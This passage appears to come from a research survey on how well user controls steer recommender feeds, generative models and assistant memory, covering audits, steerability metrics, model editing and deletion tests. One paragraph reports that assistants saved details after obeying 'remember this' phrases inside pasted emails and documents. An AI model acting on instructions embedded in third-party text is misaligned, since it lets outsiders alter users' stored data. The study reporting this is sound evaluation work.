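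The extension randomly determined what each person's button did. The button sent YouTube one of four signals or, for a placebo control group, nothing. Another group had no button. The researchers paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube recommended to that person afterwards, and called the recommendation "bad" if the two were too similar. Research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 of the 163 million pairs, and a machine-learning model estimated it for the rest.

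Mozilla's summary, *Does this button work?*, gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented, based on the assistants' judgments of pairs that were especially likely to be bad.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Mozilla concluded that the controls were inadequate because even the best one prevented fewer than half of the bad recommendations. But bad recommendations were uncommon to begin with, making up about 2.3 percent of all pairs in the comparison group, according to the results chapter, *Meager and inadequate*. If the percentages in the table held for all pairs, someone who rejected one video and then saw 1,000 recommendations would get about 23 similar ones with the placebo, 20 after "Not interested" and 13 after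 "Don't recommend channel".

People could also disagree about how many of those recommendations should count as failures. Mozilla counted every later video that resembled the rejected one, but acknowledged that a single click should perhaps not suppress a whole topic. A person who rejects one clip from Fox News may object to the channel, the presenter or just that clip. YouTube has to guess which, and Alice faced the same ambiguity when she moved Bob's hockey message.

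"Don't recommend channel" is a fairer test because its meaning is clear. In the comparison group, about 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. With this control, the figure was 0.1 percent, although users could reasonably have expected zero. Some users may have gone back to the channel themselves, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

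The buttons' location also affected how often people used them. People with the extension's one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. That difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. Among people who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference was significant.

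A later test on YouTube, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which control works best. It used scripted accounts, and "Not interested" was clearly the most effective control. The results most likely differ because a scripted account can reject unwanted videos consistently, as the TikTok accounts did, whereas Mozilla measured the effect of real people's occasional clicks. A button that works with persistent use can still disappoint someone who presses it once. YouTube may also have changed between the studies.

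### How quickly findings expire

Platforms change so often that old results may not describe the current feed. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier audits of TikTok. The original researchers had found that following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed, but more than three years after the main original study, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos had the strongest effect.

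TikTok may never have taken into account many of the likes and follows being tested, so the result may not mean that it had started to give explicit signals less weight. The researchers then used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The records of what the accounts had watched were almost perfect, but most of their likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the app.

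Audits with simulated users can mislead in other ways. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it. Feeds also varied widely between accounts that behaved identically, with an average similarity of only about 10 percent, down from 35 percent in the earlier study. Researchers with only one account on each side of a comparison could easily mistake this ordinary variation for the effect of a control, so audits need comparison accounts and repeated runs.

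The choice of measure can also change the result. Mosnar and colleagues compared videos by their hashtags. If two videos share two of ten hashtags, a strict measure scores them as 20 percent similar, while a lenient one that requires only a single match scores them as 100 percent. When the researchers tested the effect of a user's country, feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds from the same country under the strict measure. Under the lenient measure, feeds from different countries were about 65 percent similar, and feeds from the same country were 80 to 90 percent similar.

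Audit results should therefore include a date. The findings from 2026 are the best evidence on TikTok's "Not Interested" button, but they cover only one version of the app and three topics.

### What a user could ever reach

Simulated accounts show what can happen when someone uses a feed in a particular way. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed script with a program that learns by trial and error which likes, views and skips steer TikTok towards a chosen topic. In one case, its account was shown twice as much negative content about mental health as a comparison account, so a user could steer the feed that way. If the program had failed, a sequence of actions it hadn't tried might still have worked.

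With access to the model, it is possible to settle the question mathematically. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, call an item reachable for a user if some permitted change to that user's ratings would cause the system to recommend it. They study recommenders that represent each item and each user as a list of numbers learned from ratings. To predict a user's rating of an item, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

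predicted rating = (*q*₁ × *p*₁) + (*q*₂ × *p*₂) + …

where the *q*s describe the item and the *p*s describe the user. The system recommends the unseen item with the highest prediction.

Suppose a small film service describes each film with two numbers, which roughly correspond to comedy and suspense. Its four films are a comedy at (4, 0), a thriller at (0, 4), a comedy-thriller at (1, 1) and a documentary at (−2, −2). The table shows the predictions for four users, on a scale where 0 is average.

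| User | Comedy | Thriller | Comedy-thriller | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), likes comedy | **4** | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| (0, 1), likes suspense | 0 | **4** | 1 | −2 |
| (1, 1), likes both | **4** | **4** | 2 | −4 |
| (−1, −1), dislikes both | −4 | −4 | −2 | **4** |

The comedy-thriller never comes first, even for the user who likes both comedy and suspense. No other user would change this, because its position is a weighted average of the other three:

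(1, 1) = 0.375 × (4, 0) + 0.375 × (0, 4) + 0.25 × (−2, −2)

The comedy-thriller's predicted rating is therefore the same weighted average of the other three films' predicted ratings, so it cannot be higher than the highest of them. On a graph, the comedy-thriller lies inside the triangle formed by the other three films. Dean and colleagues prove that, in general, an item can come first for some user only if it is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the items.

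An item that some users can reach may still be out of reach for others. Suppose a new user has rated only one film, an older comedy at (2, 0), on a scale from −2 to 2. The service chooses the user's numbers to fit the ratings, with a small penalty (here 1) that keeps the numbers from becoming too large. For a rating *r*, this gives

*p* = (2*r* ÷ (2² + 1), 0) = (0.4*r*, 0)

The second number is always 0, so the thriller's prediction is always 0, and no rating of the older comedy can put the thriller first. The new comedy comes first if the user likes the older one, and otherwise the documentary does. Once the user also rates an older thriller, whose numbers are (0, 2), the second number can change and the new thriller becomes reachable. In general, suppose that every item can come first for someone and that ratings can take any value. A user can then reach every item by changing their ratings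 of as many sufficiently different items as the model has dimensions.

A user may have to give dishonest ratings to reach an item. If this user loved both older films equally, the new comedy and the new thriller would tie. To put the thriller first, the user would have to underrate the older comedy. Dean and colleagues account for this by measuring how difficult each change is, for example by how far the new ratings are from the old ones.

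Real services recommend several items at once and leave out those a user has already seen, and both practices make more items reachable. A list of two would show the comedy-thriller to the user who likes comedy. Even so, Dean and colleagues found that some films appeared unreachable in models trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the website MovieLens. They tested whether each film could be recommended to any user with a history of fewer than 100 films. Only about 60 percent of the films passed with 16 dimensions, compared with about 99 percent with 256 or 512. The test can miss some reachable films, so these percentages are minimums. The films that failed tended to be less popular, and if nobody sees them, they will not gain the ratings that might make them reachable.

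Users who could respond only to five new films could reach more of the catalogue with smaller models, since five ratings can do little to change a user's position in a 512-dimensional model. Five random films also gave users slightly more reach than the five they were predicted to like best.

Reachability sets an upper limit on control, because users cannot bring an item into their feed if every possible input leaves it out. Showing that an item is reachable does not show that users would find the right input. The analysis also covers only one round of recommendations from a fairly simple model, and the exact calculation requires the model's parameters, which outside researchers seldom have for a commercial feed.

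### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. If a platform offers several options for ordering content, it must let users choose between them and change their choice at any time, using a function that is easy to find. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling.

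These articles give users a way to choose or switch off a type of personalisation. They do not require a "Not interested" button to have any particular effect, so a platform could comply with both and still respond weakly to corrections.

Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. The auditors had tested the same duty in different ways:

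| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported about users' options |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the options had an influence |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Confirmed that users could find the options and change them |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not get enough evidence that the options had worked properly throughout the period |

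Only the YouTube auditors reported checking the effect on recommendations, and they did not say how large it was. Solarova and colleagues add that the audits overlooked whether users understood the options or noticed any difference. They also point out that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their evidence, while other platforms received positive ones based on claims with little published support. If this continues, auditors will have a reason to examine less or admit less. However, the public reports omit confidential annexes, which may describe more thorough tests.

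Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users. Two of them also worked on the attempt to repeat the TikTok audits, so they know the difficulties first-hand. Regulators could reduce some of these difficulties by requiring platforms to confirm which of a test account's actions they had recorded. Tests with simulated users can't show whether people understand an option, so an audit would need real people as well.

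### Controls in plain language

Platforms have begun to let people describe what they want to see. In June 2026, Instagram extended its personalisation controls to the main feed, but Bell (2026) notes in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Later that month, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that further experiments still did not address some of users' biggest requests. In October, Facebook added a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*.

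Letting users write instructions in plain language could remove some of the ambiguity of a button. A user can write "no betting tips, but keep the match highlights", which no single click can express. But a platform may accept the instruction without acting on it, and there is little independent evidence on how well these controls work.

*Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a live test by the system's own builders. Their feed uses a language model to interpret feedback and offers buttons suited to the post on screen. Users of the full system gave less negative feedback about their recommendations than users of the existing feed. The new buttons alone raised clicks by 3.3 percent but did not significantly improve the feed.

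In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) studied a tool that lets people build their own feeds on the social network Bluesky. Ten people compared three versions with increasingly rich controls. They used broad controls to set a direction, actions on individual posts to refine it, and filters to remove content. Richer controls did not necessarily feel like more work; whether people could check and repair the result mattered more.

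Other designs try to make that easier. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log of every instruction a user has given, with buttons to strengthen, weaken or rewrite each one. Wu and colleagues showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with a diary that linked their actions to changes in the feed. Both ideas resemble the history that people wanted for topic models, but neither source tests whether a working feed would follow the user's changes.

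A researcher could test these controls with three cloned accounts, giving the first the instruction "fewer cooking videos", using the "Not Interested" button on the second, and leaving the third alone. The researcher would then watch videos in the same way on all three and compare their feeds over several weeks. Adding an instruction such as "keep the baking videos" would show whether the feed follows the exception or removes all food videos.

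## Steering and correcting generative models

People also use plain language to control generative models, which produce text or images from a written instruction called a prompt. A user may be trying to change the current output, what the system stores for later, or the model itself.

| What changes | Example | How long it lasts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current output | "Make this email shorter" | Usually one conversation | Any user |
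| Stored memories and preferences | "Remember that I'm vegetarian" | Across conversations, until someone deletes them | Users and the assistant |
| The model's weights | Further training on better examples | Until the next change to the model | Mostly developers |

Chatting with an assistant does not change its weights. As Ohrimenko (2026) explains in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, the assistant stores messages separately from the weights and gives the model some of them as context, the text that accompanies a new prompt. So someone who asks for a shorter email today may get another long one tomorrow. Only changes to memory or weights last, and most users cannot access the weights.

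### What a model can produce and what a user can get

If an image generator doesn't give users the picture they want, it may be unable to produce that picture, or they may not have found the right prompt. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two:

best possible result − user's result = (best possible result − model's best result) + (model's best result − user's result)

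The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose a perfect picture for a presentation would be worth 10 to a user, the best one the model can make is worth 9, and the user ends up with one worth 5. The producibility gap is 10 − 9 = 1 and the steerability gap is 9 − 5 = 4, so a model that was easier to direct would help this user more than one that could make better pictures.

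Researchers seldom know exactly what a user wants or what the model's best attempt would look like. Vafa and colleagues solved both problems by giving people a goal that the model had already produced:

1. The researchers gave the model a random caption and kept the resulting picture as the goal.
2. A participant saw the picture but not the caption, and had five attempts to recreate it with the same model.
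3. Other people rated how close the attempts came.

The producibility gap is zero in this task, so any remaining difference is a failure of steering.

In the main experiment, 277 people tried to recreate 554 pictures using ten image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Raters found 60 percent of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with 10 percent. The fifth attempt was closer to the target picture than the first in 62 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

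Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. For 54 percent of first prompts, raters thought the prompt described the goal better than it described the picture the model made from it. In those cases, the user had described the goal reasonably well, but the model had not followed the description.

Vafa and colleagues also tested how much people learned from seeing their results. They had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. With the same number of attempts as people had, the best rewrite achieved 52 percent of people's improvement. The best of 20 rewrites achieved 87 percent. The researchers treat this as an estimate of improvement due to chance, but they asked the language model for "more detailed" versions, and extra detail may help whatever the goal is.

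Recreating one particular picture is also harder than most everyday tasks. Someone who needs a drawing of a rocket would probably accept many different rockets, so the 60 percent figure does not show how often people fail in ordinary use. These image generators are no longer current.

A model can be easy to steer because it can do very little. When Vafa and colleagues restricted the random starting points that one model could use, people came closer to their goals, but the model could produce fewer of the pictures people might want. A steerability score should therefore come with a measure of what the model can produce.

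In a smaller experiment with language models, 62 people tried to make a model rewrite a news headline to match a goal headline. Raters were very satisfied with fewer than one in five results, and the last attempt was better than the first only about half the time. However, participants could not use words that appeared only in the goal headline, which stopped them from dictating the answer but also ruled out prompts a real user would try.

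### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

Vafa and colleagues then tested a different way to steer. Users wrote one prompt, and the program offered two variations of the resulting picture. They could pick one or keep what they had, and the program offered variations of their choice. In one version, the variations always differed from the current picture by a fixed amount. In another, the program had learned from simulated users when to offer large or small changes.

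The researchers recruited 500 people to compare these methods on pictures of ordinary scenes and of abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first, according to an automatic measure of similarity.

| Method | Ordinary scenes | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 55% | 56% |
| Choosing pictures | 62% | 67% |
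| Choosing pictures, with learned variations | 74% | 71% |

On average, learned variations improved the results more than twice as much as rewriting prompts did. All three methods used the same image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so this is good evidence that the way users give input matters. The advantage of learned variations is less certain than that of choosing pictures, because the program was trained on the same similarity measure the researchers used to judge the results. Human raters would have been a more independent test.

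### Too little change and the wrong change

The distance between a result and its goal does not show what went wrong. If a user asks a model to make a report harder to read but no more formal, the model might not make it hard enough, or it might also make it more formal. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures these errors separately.

Each text gets a score from 0 to 1 on properties such as reading difficulty and formality, so it can be plotted as a point on a graph. Suppose the original report is at (0.3, 0.4) for difficulty and formality, the user wants (0.7, 0.4), and the model produces (0.6, 0.7).

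- **Steering error** is the straight-line distance from the result to the goal: √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32.
- **Miscalibration** is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change: 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25.
- **Orthogonality** is the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the total distance the text moved: 0.3 ÷ 0.42, or 0.71.

Lower scores are better for all three. Miscalibration is the distance between adherence and 1. The report moved 0.3 of the requested 0.4, which would be an adherence of 0.75 and a miscalibration of 0.25. Overshooting by the same amount would also give a miscalibration of 0.25, so overshoots cannot cancel out undershoots in an average, although they can with adherence.

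Orthogonality resembles instability, but it is a share of the total change, so a tiny edit can score badly even if its side effects are also tiny. It also counts some errors that are not side effects. If a user asks for a text to become harder and longer by equal amounts, and it becomes harder but stays the same length, orthogonality is again 0.71, even though nothing the user wanted to keep has changed.

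Chang and colleagues tested requests to change three of four text properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest median orthogonality of the models tested, at 0.72. Chang and colleagues conclude that side effects are pervasive, but some of that score must come from making the requested changes in the wrong proportions.

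Their simpler tests are better evidence of side effects. When they asked Llama 3.3 to make texts harder to read and did not mention formality, the texts tended to become more formal too. The model also did worse when a request went against this tendency. Its median steering error was 0.40 when they asked it to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.54 when they asked for opposite directions.

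Larger models were better at making the right amount of change, but hardly better on orthogonality. More detailed prompts also helped models make the right amount of change, but no wording solved the problem of side effects. Chang and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by rewarding it for low error. Each request in this test was to change either reading difficulty or formality and leave the other alone, so orthogonality measured only unrequested changes. The table gives averages.

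| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.39 | 1.46 | 0.03 |

Training on the full steering error made the model much better at carrying out requests and left side effects about the same. The original model had few side effects partly because it copied the text unchanged in 13 percent of cases, which the trained model never did. In the last two rows, improving one measure made the other much worse, so a developer should not optimise either alone.

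Developers, but not ordinary users, can also steer a model by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied this method to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1. It was slightly better than prompting at giving the model a personality trait but much worse at making it imitate a public figure. Average relevance to the user's question fell to 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting, and stronger steering made answers less relevant and less coherent. A later comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), considered the intended effect together with eleven kinds of side effect and found that no activation-steering method was clearly better than prompting, which ordinary users can already do.

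### Editing a fact in the weights

Model editing changes a model's weights to correct a particular fact without retraining the whole model. For example, a developer might edit a language model after an airline moves its head office from Dallas to Denver. Researchers usually score such edits with three kinds of question.

| Measure | Test question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Where is the airline's head office? | Denver |
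| Generalisation | Which city is the airline run from? | Denver |
| Locality | Where is a rival airline's head office? | The same as before |

Each score is the share of questions of that kind that the model gets right. An edit that works only for the exact wording of the request could score 100 percent for success, 0 for generalisation and 100 for locality. An edit that makes the model answer "Denver" for every airline could score 100 percent for success and generalisation but 0 for locality. Both average 67 percent, even though each fails one measure completely. Researchers therefore often use the harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of the three scores is 0.

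Success corresponds to adherence in the topic-model scores, and low locality corresponds to high instability. Generalisation has no equivalent there, but it matters for the email sorter, whose user wants one correction to also apply to the next hotel's message. The questions that test locality need to be chosen carefully, because a correction should change some other answers too. For example, if the airline's head office has moved to Denver, the model should also change the time zone it gives for the office.

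When an ordinary user tells an assistant about the move, the assistant may store the correction and include it in later prompts, but the model's weights don't change and still encode the old fact. Whether the correction lasts therefore depends on the assistant's memory.

### Who decides what an assistant remembers

Chat assistants can store short notes about a user, search past conversations, or both. OpenAI tells users on its memory help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", but users rarely ask ChatGPT to save anything. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory updates from the donated ChatGPT records of 80 people and found that users had explicitly requested only 4 percent of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates and found that 4.64 percent came from direct commands.

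Dash and colleagues looked for requests by searching messages for words such as "remember" and "save". This search would have missed an instruction such as "from now on, answer in French", so the true share may be somewhat higher. They also found that 84 percent of the memories reflected what the user had told ChatGPT. Of the memories, 28 percent contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7 percent contained especially sensitive data, such as health information.

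Users can still control an assistant that automatically saves too much if they can see everything it has saved and remove what they do not want.

### Seeing what is stored

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether people can see what assistants have stored. They invented two people, each with 83 personal details unusual enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them, and mentioned those details to five assistants in ordinary conversations about other tasks. They then deleted the conversations but kept the saved memories, and looked for the details in three ways. The table shows the share of the 83 details that each method revealed on free accounts in June and July 2026.

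| Assistant | On the page that lists memories | When asked "What do you remember about me?" | When asked about each detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |

On average, the share of details revealed rose from 21 percent on the memory pages to 42 percent with specific questions, so the pages showed only about half of what the assistants could reveal. Jarin and colleagues describe this gap as about 20 percent, but it is 21 percentage points. Claude was the exception, since specific questions revealed no more than its page did. But Claude named few of the details on that page when asked what it remembered, so asking an assistant what it remembers is not a reliable substitute for a complete list.

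Asking specific questions does not produce a complete list either. Only 35 percent of ChatGPT's answers to them gave the right detail, even though it revealed 71 percent of the details at some point. A user who asks once and gets the reply "I don't know" cannot conclude that the assistant has stored nothing.

Assistants can also mistake other people's words for a request from the user. Jarin and colleagues pasted in emails and documents that contained phrases such as "remember this", then asked only for a summary or rewrite of the text. Copilot stored 65 percent of the details in these conversations, compared with 40 percent in ordinary ones. Claude stored 47 percent, compared with 31 percent.

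*What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research in which people rated chatbots with memory more highly if they could see the memory. It also notes that people often don't fully understand what assistants remember or how it affects the assistants' answers. A memory page could therefore make users feel more in control than they are if it leaves out things they might want to correct.

### Whether deletion changes later answers

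Jarin and colleagues next deleted all the conversations and saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each detail again. The table gives the share of answers that still revealed the right detail. Replika's first figure is calculated from the published average.

| Assistant | With saved memories | After deleting everything |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 25% | 24% |
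| Gemini | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 10% | 1% |

Deletion worked almost completely for Gemini and Claude in this test but made little difference for Copilot. ChatGPT still revealed details including a bowel disease and an estrangement from parents. These results are worrying, but they are based on only two invented people and varied a great deal. When the researchers had used pasted documents instead of ordinary conversations, only 2 percent of Copilot's answers revealed details after deletion. Some companies say deletion takes time, so repeating the questions after several weeks would help distinguish a delay from a failure.

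Deleting a single fact is harder than deleting everything, because an assistant may have repeated that fact elsewhere. In an example from Ohrimenko, a user asked Copilot to forget something. It disappeared from the list of saved memories, but Copilot mentioned it again later because it was still in the conversation history. With Gemini, deleting the messages that mentioned Paris left other replies from which the model could infer where the user lived.

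Ohrimenko's solution, DeLLM, records which earlier messages the model received when it wrote each reply. Suppose message 1 is "I live in Paris", and the model received it when writing replies 2, 4 and 8. Deleting message 1 also deletes those three replies and any later replies that drew on them. If every reply used the whole conversation, this rule would delete almost everything, so DeLLM gives the model at most five relevant messages at a time.

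In a test with 100 invented people, a version of GPT-5 nano with ordinary memory still answered 98.5 percent of questions about facts it had been told to forget. With DeLLM, the figure was 2.5 percent, close to the 1.7 percent for a model with no memory, and it still answered every question about the other facts. The ordinary version was a weak baseline because it kept the whole conversation and had only an instruction to remove things on request. In tests of ordinary recall on shorter conversations, DeLLM answered 69 percent of questions correctly, against 76 percent for the ordinary version, perhaps because it sometimes failed to retrieve the right message. On a much longer set of facts, it did slightly better than the ordinary version (84 percent against 82 percent), probably because the model received only relevant messages. When deleting a fact, DeLLM can miss related ones that the user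 mentioned separately, such as running beside the Seine.

### Scoring a request to forget

An assistant can stop repeating a fact without having forgotten it. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) gives the example of a user who describes three bicycles, later mentions buying a fourth, and then asks the assistant to forget the purchase. The assistant should then say that the user has three bicycles. If it refuses to discuss bicycles, it has hidden too much. The test also checks the stored memory, because the assistant could answer correctly while still holding a record of the purchase.

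Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built a larger test with 135 requests to forget across 50 artificial conversations. Each conversation has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembers that fact in the second version. Without this comparison, a system that never stored anything would get a perfect score.

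The researchers tested six memory systems, along with language models that received the whole conversation. The table shows some of the results. "Forgot" is the share of questions for which the system no longer gave the unwanted fact, or gave the new one if the user had asked for a replacement. "Kept" is the share of questions about other facts that it still answered correctly, and "resisted" is the share of attempts to extract the forgotten fact that failed.

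| System and language model | Forgot | Kept | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 9% | 80% | 5% |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 20% | 26% |
| Whole conversation, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27% | 73% | 28% |
| LangMem, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 74% | 36% |

LangMem did much better with one language model than with the other, so the memory software alone does not determine how well a system forgets. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it deleted facts that nobody had asked it to delete, including the user's street address. Other systems had no way to act on a request during the conversation, and one of them stored "forget my address" as another message.

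No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5 percent). This pass rate makes the systems look worse than their separate scores do, because to pass a request, a system must correctly answer every question about it and three about other memories, or about 15 questions on average. A system that answered each question correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a fifth of the requests. But the separate scores are also poor, and they come from memory systems running on 2026 models.

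Replacing a fact worked better than removing one. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 62 percent of the time. However, the old value usually remained in memory and came back when the researchers tried to extract it. This could matter a great deal to someone who has moved to escape a violent partner, though it may not matter for a fact like a favourite restaurant.

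Users may also want to set rules in advance instead of deleting facts one at a time. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of "user sovereignty", along with the ability to inspect, correct and delete memories. Its tests cover whether a system obeys rules about what to store. They do not yet cover rules about when to use a memory, such as "don't mention my health when I'm writing to colleagues", or whether the system asks permission when the user has told it to.

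## When obeying feedback does not serve the user

A system can do exactly what its feedback indicates and still leave the user worse off. The user may have made a mistake, the company may have pooled the user's ratings with everyone else's, or the system may have helped create the preference it is now satisfying. In each case, the system can still get a high adherence score.

### Edits that made recommendations worse

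In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (2007), Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues expected that letting people correct the system's record of their interests would improve their news recommendations. Their program, YourNews, built a profile from the words in the articles a person had read, then ranked new articles by how well they matched it. In one version, users could see the profile, delete words and add others, and the ranking changed immediately. The program followed each deletion exactly, ignoring the deleted word completely.

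Ten graduate students collected articles for reports on school security and contaminated food. Each used the editable version for one topic and a version with a hidden profile for the other. They worked in two sessions, and the second had about ten more days of news available.

| | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the items in users' reports that were relevant | 87% | 75% |
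| Main events covered, school security | 78% | 71% |
| Main events covered, contaminated food | 75% | 60% |
| Overall experience (out of 5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The program's own rankings were also significantly worse when people could edit their profiles. The student who edited most made 15 deletions and one addition, and got the worst recommendations. Only 30 percent of that student's 20 highest-ranked articles were relevant, compared with 94 and 100 percent for the two students who changed nothing.

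This pattern doesn't prove that the edits made the recommendations worse, because people with poor recommendations have more reason to edit. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned which version each person used for each topic, but ten people is a small sample.

Some of the edits may also have been sensible. Ahn and colleagues suggest that students deleted words to get rid of stories they had already read. The researchers scored articles only for relevance, so these stories still counted as good recommendations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the students' reports also covered fewer events.

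The students seem to have liked the editable version more, although the difference was not significant. (The paper describes 5 as the negative end of the scale but interprets higher scores as better.) In an earlier experiment by Waern, edits improved poor profiles but usually harmed good ones, and people had to wait to see the effect. Ahn and colleagues had hoped that immediate updates would let people learn from their mistakes, but they concluded that users probably couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky also advise caution in *NewsMe*, after studying another news system with editable profiles.

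### Fitting the examples on the screen

Showing a score beside each choice does not necessarily solve this problem, because people can improve the score without improving the model. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) recruited 25 people with some training in machine learning to choose which words a program should use to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones.

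Each participant's program learned from 400 reviews. It then presented 56 words one at a time, with examples of each word's use and the program's F1 scores with and without it, calculated on another 100 reviews. If the participant called a word irrelevant, the program dropped it and retrained. Finally, the researchers tested the program on 2,500 reviews not used in these decisions.

| | Before the edits | After the edits |
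|---|---|---|
| F1 on the 100 reviews behind the displayed scores | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| F1 on the 2,500 other reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The improvement people saw on the screen did not carry over to other reviews. The fall in the second row was not statistically significant, however, so the experiment does not show that the edits did harm. With only 100 reviews, classifying one more correctly raises accuracy by a percentage point. Dropping a word may therefore raise the score only because of a quirk in one or two reviews. This is called overfitting, and over 56 decisions it has many chances to build up.

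Wu and colleagues then simulated users in 97,200 runs with different data, algorithms and ways of choosing words. On average, the edits made no reliable difference. They helped slightly when the program had 500 examples and did harm when it had 5,000.

That fits Waern's finding about poor and good profiles, and the email experiments described earlier, in which naming important words helped the weaker classifier much more than the stronger one. EluciDebug's users, who improved their classifiers by changing words, started with only ten labelled messages. Users' knowledge seems to help most when the program has little data.

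A designer could give users' statements about words less weight as examples accumulate. EluciDebug instead keeps each statement as influential as before. This gives users more lasting control, but it could preserve a mistake that new examples would otherwise have corrected.

These results cover a narrow form of feedback. Participants could only keep or drop single words, and they could not see how the program used them. Wu and colleagues caution against applying the findings to interactive machine learning in general.

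### Counting the same evidence twice

User feedback can also mislead a program that has influenced it. Suppose a program finds in a small sample that reviews containing "best" tend to have high ratings. It shows this pattern to a user, who agrees partly because of having seen it. If the program treats the agreement as new evidence, it counts some of its original evidence twice.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, developed a way to discount what users were shown. The program displays its estimate of the probability that a word is relevant, and the user answers with another probability. The method assumes that users combine the estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. It then works backwards to find what the user has added:

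user's own evidence = odds of the user's answer ÷ odds of the program's estimate

The odds of a probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A result of 1 means the user's answer is not evidence either way, a higher number is evidence that the word is relevant, and a lower one is evidence that it is not. The next table applies the method to average answers from the experiment, treating each word separately. The last two columns give the program's final probability that the word is relevant.

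| Word | Program's estimate | Users' answer | Users' own evidence | Final probability without discounting | Final probability with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "best" | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| "line" | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| "recommend" | 0.16 | 0.74 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

For "best", the odds of relevance are 9 in the users' answer and about 8.1 in the program's estimate, so users have added almost nothing. Without discounting, the program multiplies the two odds and gets a probability of 0.99, which is too high. For "recommend", its result is too low. Users saw a low estimate and still thought the word was probably relevant, but the program combines their answer with that estimate again and gets 0.35. In these examples, discounting gives users exactly the probability they asked for, so guarding against overfitting does not have to reduce control.

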